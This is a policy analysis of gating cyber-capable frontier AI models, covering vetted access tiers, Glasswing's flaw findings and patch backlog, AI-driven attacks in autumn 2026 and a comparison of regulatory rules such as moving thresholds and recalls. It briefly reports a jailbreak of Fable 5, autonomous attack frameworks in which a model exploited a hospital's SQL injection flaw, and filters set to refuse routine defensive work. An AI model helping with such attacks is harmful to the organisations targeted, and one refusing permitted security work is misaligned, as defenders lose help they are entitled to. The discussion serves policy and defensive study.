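| Specialized Access | A few verified organisations | Fewest safeguards, for testing safety systems | Not reported |

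With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. On this test, Defense Access was much closer to what the public gets. Defense Access is the only tier open to independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, according to an Anthropic help page. A small firm can still apply for any tier if it uses the API.

Vetted users give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), a French trade report, describes the programme as trading closer monitoring for fewer filters. An earlier version of the programme required members to let Anthropic retain their data, so customers with a no-retention arrangement needed a separate workspace. Logs help the developer catch a vetted user who turns to crime, but a penetration tester's logs may describe unfixed security holes in a client's network.

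### What the partners found

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic, though some of the increase may be because Mozilla searched harder the second time. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them rated high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

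The totals are harder to interpret. In October Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by then. The company based the count on a survey of only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But finding a flaw only helps defenders once someone fixes it, and outsiders can't check repairs in the partners' private code.

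Open-source repairs are easier to follow because Anthropic keeps a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a security firm's analysis, examined the ledger as it stood on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
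| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Recorded as fixed | 217 |

The ledger records fixes for 4.3% of the roughly 5,080 findings that have reached a maintainer. This is a fairer measure than the recorded fix rate for all findings, about 0.6%, because most findings have never reached a maintainer.

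The ledger probably omits some fixes. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger listed 202 fixes in September, while Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421. Even if the true number is twice the ledger's, more than nine in ten of the reported flaws remain open. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

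### Why repairs lag

Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report the maintainer can use. Anthropic said on 8 October that it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. That is roughly 1,000 a month since the launch of Glasswing. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take almost two years, while open-weight models have been catching up with frontier models in four to seven months.

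Maintainers are the next bottleneck. By late May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch such a flaw at two weeks, but that figure presumably leaves out the flaws not yet patched.

In October, Anthropic launched a free scanner for open-source projects that lets maintainers check the findings themselves. This shifts work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. Anthropic, by contrast, claims in its ledger that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. Results from one project can't disprove that figure, and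 curl may be unusual. But Garrity also found that maintainers rated only 51.3% of a set of findings as high or critical, whereas Claude rated 91.5% that way.

AI can write patches too, but people still need to review them because they can introduce new flaws. Rushed patching can also break things. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that US policymakers were concerned in November about outages that seemed to result partly from widespread patching of AI-found flaws.

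By convention, researchers publish the flaws they find after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, will publish after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and will shorten the wait to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). A deadline gives software makers a reason to fix flaws, but if an overloaded project misses it, attackers can read about a flaw they can still exploit. The 30 days of early government access in Executive Order 14409 are much shorter than the usual 90, so a flaw found on the first day could easily still be unpatched when that period ends.

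### What the filters block

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. The filters block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. They also block requests that look only slightly suspicious, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A weak jailbreak may then unlock only the requests in this margin and nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

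CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that security professionals complained that the model refused routine defensive work. When the filters block a request, it goes to the older Opus 4.8 instead, so the user still gets some help, but from a weaker model.

Anthropic's account gives no rate for these false refusals. The rate can't be calculated from the CyScenarioBench results, because the benchmark's tasks are attacks. To measure it, a tester would have to collect real requests from defenders and count how many the filters block.

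Even a filter that rarely misses an attacker may block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 security requests come from attackers, and the filter blocks 99% of those and 20% of the rest. It would stop 99 harmful requests and 1,980 legitimate ones. Vetting lets the developer relax the filter for people who are probably defenders, but it doesn't help defenders who haven't applied or don't qualify.

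### Who is left out

Access to the best models now gives security companies a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI developers help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The Center for American Progress warned that when officials help choose the customers in secret, they could also favour some firms.

Allies also have reason to worry about restricted access. When access to Mythos 5 returned in June, a set of American organisations got it first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners at home and abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the export ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Leaving allies out can also hurt Americans, because they use software that people in other countries maintain.

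### The case for wider access

On 14 June, two days after the recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 100 security experts and executives, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that they called Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and wrote that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without good reason while Chinese models were only months behind. According to SC Media, they also argued that the reported jailbreak enabled only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that governments have a right to regulate their companies but calls for a more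 transparent process.

Two of the letter's arguments are in tension. If other models are about as good at this work, withdrawing Mythos does little harm to defenders, and restoring it gives little help to attackers. A sudden shutdown would still disrupt anyone who has built tools around the model, and the letter's complaint about process applies whether or not other models are as good.

The administration had wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries obtained similar models. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the June restrictions risked wasting that opportunity. He would spread the tools widely among defenders and accept that some attackers would get them too. He also wants the government to pay for access when companies won't, and to arrange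 testing of neglected open-source projects and industrial control systems.

Supporters of restricted access reply that public release would give attackers the model before the flaws it can find are patched. When Anthropic published its May update, 455 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched. An attacker with the same model could have searched the same code. Anthropic said then that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

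The ledger marks more than 1,650 findings as duplicates, which is some evidence that other people find the same flaws. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first. Some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own scans. If outsiders did find many of these flaws, that supports the case for a gate but also weakens it, because some of those outsiders presumably had no access to Mythos.

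Wider access seems most useful to organisations that can repair their own code. In three weeks, companies used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws, far more than the open-source ledger recorded in seven months. Those flaws may have been less serious, but the companies didn't have to wait for volunteers. Ferren's proposal for public money would probably help open-source projects more than his proposal for more users, because they already have more findings than they can check.

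### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September, according to the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post from 24 November. Attackers were using frameworks that let a model plan and run an attack with little supervision. Developers built these frameworks for authorised testing, so they raise the same problem as the penetration-testing tools that export controls struggled to exempt. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

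Artex, the framework drawing most attention, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that his firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Some of these groups do well enough with older open models such as DeepSeek's.

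Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to the database behind a website.

The NCSC said none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A gate on new frontier models could not have stopped attackers from using open models they already had. Glasswing would not have helped much either, since its members mostly look for unknown flaws. Better checks on ordinary customers might have stopped some of the attacks that used resold access, but we can't tell from the NCSC's wording how many there were.

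The timing alone is weak evidence that GLM-5.3, whose weights came out on 25 August, caused the rise. Loui's examples involved older models, and better frameworks or lower prices could explain the increase just as well.

The attack record also can't show that gates are useless. Attackers may have used older models partly because they couldn't get the best ones. The NCSC noted that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so its evidence probably overrepresents clumsy attacks. Gates are mainly meant to delay skilled groups that quietly exploit unknown flaws, and those attacks are much harder to spot.

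VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders found and patched the flaws first. A more informative test would be to track how often attackers use previously unknown flaws, now that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public. A sharp rise over the next few months would suggest that restricting models like Mythos had been delaying such attacks.

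## Which gating rules survive when capabilities are general and copied?

No single rule works well for both closed and open-weight models. For closed models, the most promising combination places testing and security duties on large developers, restricts a model's hacking abilities only while nobody can download an equivalent, and lets officials withdraw a model whose safeguards fail. For open-weight models, a government can usefully step in before a domestic developer publishes a model, but it can do little about models published abroad.

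### Eight rules and five tests

| Rule | How it works |
|---|---|
| Compute cutoff | A model needs government testing before release if its training took more than a set number of operations |
| Fixed capability threshold | A model that scores above a set level on cyber tests may go only to vetted users |
| Moving threshold | The same limit applies, but only while the model scores higher than the best one anyone can download |
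| Timed hold | Defenders get the model for a set period before the public does |
| Access tiers | Users must prove who they are, and sometimes what they do, before they can use the model for hacking tasks |
| Safeguard standard | The public may use a model once its safeguards have withstood a set jailbreak test |
| Developer duties | A company that spends enough on AI must test, secure and report on all its frontier work |
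| Recall | Officials can order a developer to withdraw a model after release |

These rules can work together, and some of them have to. A timed hold, for instance, needs a threshold or some other trigger to determine which models to hold.

A good rule should pass five tests. Officials should be able to apply it before release and enforce it against an unwilling developer. It should still make sense once others have copied the capability, and it should do little to hinder defenders. Officials should also be able to correct a mistake, whether they restricted a harmless model or allowed the release of a dangerous one.

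| Rule | Works before release? | Enforceable? | After copying | Cost to defenders | Can officials correct an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cutoff | Yes, even during training | At home, from company records | Misses cheaper copies | Low if it only triggers tests | Yes, by changing the number |
| Fixed threshold | Yes, after testing | At home | Restricts models that no longer add risk | High, and rising | Yes, by changing the number |
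| Moving threshold | Yes, if the comparison is current | At home | Limit ends when it stops being useful | Moderate, for a few months | Yes for closed models |
| Timed hold | Yes | At home | Useless once an equivalent is free | Low for those let in early | Yes, because it expires |
| Access tiers | Yes | Closed models only | Useful while the best models are closed | High for those who can't qualify | Yes, user by user |
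| Safeguard standard | Yes | Closed models only | As for access tiers | Wrongly refused requests | Yes, by updating filters |
| Developer duties | Yes, including internal use | Large companies at home | Misses small copiers | Low | Yes |
| Recall | No | Closed models only | Useless once an equivalent is free | Sudden loss of tools | Yes, by restoring access |

Four cases help to distinguish the rules. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of a jailbreak. OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back at the White House's request, although the model had failed no known test. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 online from China on 16 July and published its weights soon afterwards. In the fourth case, which is hypothetical, an American start-up with ten employees downloads a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model, trains it further on writing exploits, and plans to publish the result.

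| Rule | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 | Small hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cutoff | Probably triggers a test | Probably triggers a test | Out of US reach | Misses it |
| Fixed threshold, set at Mythos Preview's level | Restricts it indefinitely | Probably restricts the strongest version | Below the line | Works only if someone tests it |
| Moving threshold | Restricts it for about five months | Restricts the strongest version for a time | Raises the comparison level | Works only if it beats the best free model |
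| Timed hold | Gives defenders a head start | Close to what happened | Out of US reach | No effect without a trigger |
| Access tiers | Already in use, but the dividing filter was in dispute | Would let ordinary users in sooner | Users can run their own copy | Users can run their own copy |
| Safeguard standard | Would have given both sides a test | Would have set a condition for release | Fails, and users can remove safeguards anyway | Users can remove safeguards |
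| Developer duties | Covers Anthropic | Covers OpenAI | Out of US reach | Start-up is too small |
| Recall | Worked within hours | Available if needed | Reaches American hosts only | Reaches hosts only |

The rules do poorly in the right-hand columns because every rule that works well for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 depends on a company that keeps the weights private and is subject to American law.

### Why a fixed number fails

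A compute cutoff has no realistic chance of catching the start-up. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as six times its parameters times its training tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than 2% of the 10²⁶ cutoff in several American laws and bills. Further training on 10 billion tokens of exploit code would add only about a thousandth of that. A cutoff low enough to include this model would also include a great many harmless ones.

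Large developers can also get strong results from smaller models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models like it also do better with more computing power for each question, which a training cutoff doesn't count. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing power used to generate training data.

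A fixed capability threshold avoids these problems because it measures hacking ability directly, but it becomes less useful once people can download models that exceed it. Suppose officials had set one in April at Mythos Preview's level. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the newer Mythos 5 on some of AISI's simulated networks. The threshold would still have restricted every new American closed model above that level, although attackers no longer needed those models. Each month defenders would have faced more restrictions and gotten less protection from them.

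### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government has already written a rule with a threshold that can change. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned AI chips, but it also introduced an export control on the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

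Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, which officials would normally have refused. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied places, such as Japan and Germany, could avoid the requirement for most destinations if they met security conditions. The rule guarded against theft and diversion of the weights. It put no new limits on using a model through an app or API, so Anthropic could have sold access to Fable 5 worldwide.

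The rule exempted all open-weight models. The bureau knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that for now their benefits outweighed their risks. It mentioned small research groups that study AI safety or defences against cyberattacks and can't negotiate access to a closed model as a large customer can. People could also train an open-weight model further without bringing it under the control, up to a limit of at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 11,000 times what the invented start-up used on its exploit training.

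Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one were exempt too. The bureau reasoned that nobody who wanted to misuse AI would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. In effect, the control applied above

max(10²⁶, C),

where C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. As open-weight models improved, C could rise above 10²⁶ and take older closed models out of the control. Officials wouldn't have to write a new rule each time.

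Defining C in operations was a mistake, because efficient developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Suppose an open-weight developer used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a closed model that used 10²⁷. On a literal reading, C would be at most 5 × 10²⁵, and the closed model would still need a licence even though anyone could download an equally capable one. A rule that compared test scores directly would avoid this problem.

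The exemption for open weights also had the odd result that an American developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a Brazilian company, a transfer officials could supervise, but not to post them on a public website.

The Trump administration announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The Associated Press reported that the technology industry and other countries had complained. These objections mostly concerned the chip limits and the ranking of countries. A moving threshold had not been tried in practice or shown to be unworkable.

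### Letting the threshold move

The case for a moving threshold is strong for closed models. Such a threshold would have limited Fable 5's hacking abilities to vetted users from the model's release on 9 June until early November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed equally well on AISI's new networks, became downloadable.

The comparison has to use cyber tests, because open-weight models catch up later in hacking than in general ability. The Diffusion Rule relied on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", so it could have ended the restriction months too early.

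Officials would also have to update the comparison often. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, the simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. An earlier CAISI report had given GLM-5.2 about 21% on that benchmark, so the two official figures for the same model differed by about 3 points, or around a third of Kimi K3's lead. A restriction should end only when an open-weight model has caught up on several tests, by more than the likely error.

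Developers need to know the current level as well. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI was no longer publishing test results. If officials keep the results secret, a company can't tell whether its next model exceeds the threshold. The law should also contain the formula for updating the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that agencies normally have to invite public comment and give reasons before they change a binding requirement. If every update had to go through that process, the threshold would always lag behind the models.

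Even a perfect comparison of capabilities doesn't account for convenience. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Running it privately requires expensive hardware, whereas anyone with a browser can use a closed model. Developers should therefore keep monitoring for misuse after the vetting requirement ends, since monitoring hinders defenders much less than excluding them does.

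### Small steps and the least careful developer

Under a moving threshold, the developer most willing to publish decides when everyone else's restrictions end. This is uncomfortable but reasonable for closed models, because if Moonshot has published an equivalent, keeping an American model from the public won't make the capability scarce again.

For open-weight releases the same approach is riskier, because each release raises the level against which officials judge the next. Suppose a rule allows any open-weight model that is at most 100 points above the best free one on CAISI's scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. Each permitted release can then multiply the odds by 10^(100/400), or about 1.8. Starting from a model that solves a given task 10% of the time, the results would be:

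| Releases at the limit | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 92% |

None of these releases broke the rule, but together they turned an attack that usually failed into one that usually works. The NTIA's advice to judge a model by its marginal risk is sensible for a single release, but over a series of releases it can allow a large increase in total risk.

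Officials could address this with a second limit, a cap on how far American open-weight releases may together raise the level in a year. They could require a fresh public decision before anyone exceeds the cap. Models that only matched what was already free wouldn't count towards it. The cap wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so it would slow the rise only when American developers were leading it. They weren't leading it in July. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described powerful American alternatives to the Chinese open models as "limited at best".

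The Diffusion Rule had no limit of either kind, because it exempted open-weight models regardless of their capabilities. A developer could have removed the control on its closed model by publishing the weights of a similar one.

### Hold the whole model or restrict some users?

GPT-5.6 is the hardest of the four cases to judge. The 13-day hold imposed little burden and didn't depend on filters that might fail. But about 20 customers could do little in that time to help defenders elsewhere, and ordinary users had to wait for a model that most of them wanted for work unrelated to security.

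The hold was also broader than the concern behind it. OpenAI described Terra, the middle of GPT-5.6's three versions, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. The public could already use GPT-5.5, so there was probably little security reason to delay Terra. A threshold based on test scores could have held back only Sol, the strongest version.

Access tiers are better than a complete hold if the developer's filters can separate hacking from other work. The public then gets the model for ordinary tasks, while vetted defenders can use it to find and test flaws. If the filters fail, everyone effectively has top-tier access. The fairest approach is therefore a short hold while testers attack the safeguards, then access tiers if the safeguards pass. Identity checks would also make it harder to use fake accounts to collect the model's answers for distillation, though criminals can still buy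 access from someone who has passed the checks.

A safeguard standard needs to define failure, because testers can find a jailbreak for nearly any model. Under the moving threshold, a safeguard fails if a jailbreak gives users more help with an attack than the best downloadable model would. If government testers had confirmed Anthropic's claim that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the Fable 5 exploit, and had found nothing worse with the same jailbreak, officials would have had no reason to recall Fable 5. If the testers had found something worse, Anthropic would have known what to fix.

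Recall is still worth having because tests before release will miss things. It should be the last resort for closed models, with published grounds and a stated condition for restoring access. Relying on recall alone would let attackers use the model before officials acted.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI companies as entities, much as governments regulate banks. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would apply to the company's security, internal use of models and staff vetting, as well as to the models it sells. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology policy office.

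Their best argument is that if a dangerous test result brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to run the test. A company that is already covered because of its spending gains nothing by skipping the test, particularly if the law requires it. This is a good reason to use spending to decide who must test, and test results to decide what happens to each model.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, let an insider tamper with its monitoring, or combine several models that are safe separately but dangerous together. A rule about individual models, or a gate that applies only at public release, could miss all of these. A company's spending is easier to check than a model's hacking ability, and it changes more slowly than models do.

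The main objection is that a company can spend little and still release a dangerous model. The invented start-up would spend a tiny fraction of $1 billion, and once it published its model, the number of people who could misuse it would not depend on the company's size. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking through additional training in a couple of months, so a small team starting from a good open-weight model might also make substantial progress. Lowering the limit enough to include such teams would burden thousands of ordinary companies.

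A spending threshold may also discourage companies just below it from growing. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about OpenAI's proposed federal framework, where audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier. The duties could instead rise gradually with spending, but that would make the law harder to administer.

Developer duties don't settle whether a particular model should be released, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those duties should be. Their proposal therefore works better as a basis for a release gate than as a replacement for one.

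### Open weights at home

The White House framework of August 2026 exempts open-weight models. Exempting them leaves the largest gap in a release gate, because officials can't undo their release.

A rule covering American open-weight developers is feasible if it is narrow. It could require them to notify the government 30 days before publishing the weights of any model that scores above the best free model on cyber tests. Government testers would check the score with the model's safeguards off. If the model was clearly ahead on complete attacks, officials could delay publication for a few months while defenders used a hosted version. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar principle, that the degree of openness should depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

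This rule would need a new statute and would probably face a free-speech challenge. It would also burden researchers somewhat, though most university models would fall far below the threshold, and a quick test on published tasks could show that. The burden would be greater for a company trying to lead in open models, because a rival abroad could publish first.

Open weights have real benefits, including for security. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attempted hack by OpenAI models in July, according to The Decoder. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights make AI more accessible and adaptable because anyone can inspect them and run them on their own machines. Microsoft has a commercial interest here because it sells the computing services on which many customers run such models.

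Developers of closed models have an interest in restricting open ones. David Sacks wrote in July that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that every three to five months, those labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. A rule based on a published test score would be harder to use against competitors than one that left the decision to officials.

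### Open weights abroad

The case of Kimi K3 shows that a warning does little when the testers have no authority to stop a release. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model online and four days before the company's own deadline for releasing the weights. This was early enough to inform the decision, but the decision was Moonshot's, and TechInformed reports that the company then released the weights.

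A voluntary American review gives the US government no leverage over such a company. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of models from Moonshot and Alibaba, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, warned that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese open-source companies.

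The administration has considered stronger measures, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the administration had backed off for now after objections from Silicon Valley. An earlier idea was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

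These measures would reduce lawful use more than attacks. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but it puts no such condition on internal use. An attacker with enough hardware can run a private copy, and a licence or an American ban would hardly deter them. A hosting ban might stop some poorly equipped criminals if they couldn't find a host in another country.

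Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also argues that a ban would fail, because it can't recall weights that have already been downloaded. The article proposes testing Chinese models, publishing the results and using them to set standards for cloud providers and business customers. The Commerce Department could later use its powers over technology supply chains to restrict particular models or uses, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. The article estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI robust capacity for regular tests. The tests would be worth that money even if no restriction followed, since a moving threshold depends on knowing what the best foreign models can do.

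Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and would let governments require every model to pass safety tests before entering the market. This treats American and Chinese developers alike, but its effect would depend heavily on what is tested. Testing safeguards would come close to banning capable open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Testing capability would be fairer, although anyone willing to ignore the law could still get a model that failed.

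Preventing copying might help more. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defends open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days in total when Kimi K3 launched. Automated accounts can collect a lot of output in that time, so the accusation may be true, but Fable 5 seems unlikely to be the source of most of Kimi K3's ability. Stricter limits on access to American models could slow some rivals without stopping them.

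### The best combinations

For closed models, Congress could require large developers to test for cyber-offence capability during training, protect the weights, and report results above the level of the best model that is free to download. A model clearly above that level would go first to a wide group of defenders. After a short hold, the public could use it with its hacking abilities restricted, provided the safeguards had passed testing. The restrictions would end once an equivalent model was free to download, or on a fixed date unless officials justified an extension. If the safeguards failed later, the model could be recalled.

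Under this combination, Fable 5's partners would have had access before the public, and the argument about the jailbreak would have depended on a test. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been held back until a known end point, while the weaker versions could have come out at once. Kimi K3 would have come out as it did. The start-up would have had to give notice only if its model beat the best free one, and a criminal group doing the same work in secret would have ignored the rule.

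The combination works only if the most capable models stay closed and at least a few months ahead, and if tests are good enough to show a clear lead. All the leading American developers must also be under the same rule, or users and distillers will move to whichever equivalent model is unrestricted. Defenders must be able to fix the flaws they find, which many open-source projects could not do in 2026.

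If the tests prove too unreliable, a short hold on every new frontier model from a large developer would be simpler, though it would delay some harmless ones. If developers of open-weight models catch up completely, the moving threshold will end nearly every restriction on closed models. Developer duties would still protect unreleased models and training methods from theft, but the government would do better to work on repairing software than on controlling access to models.
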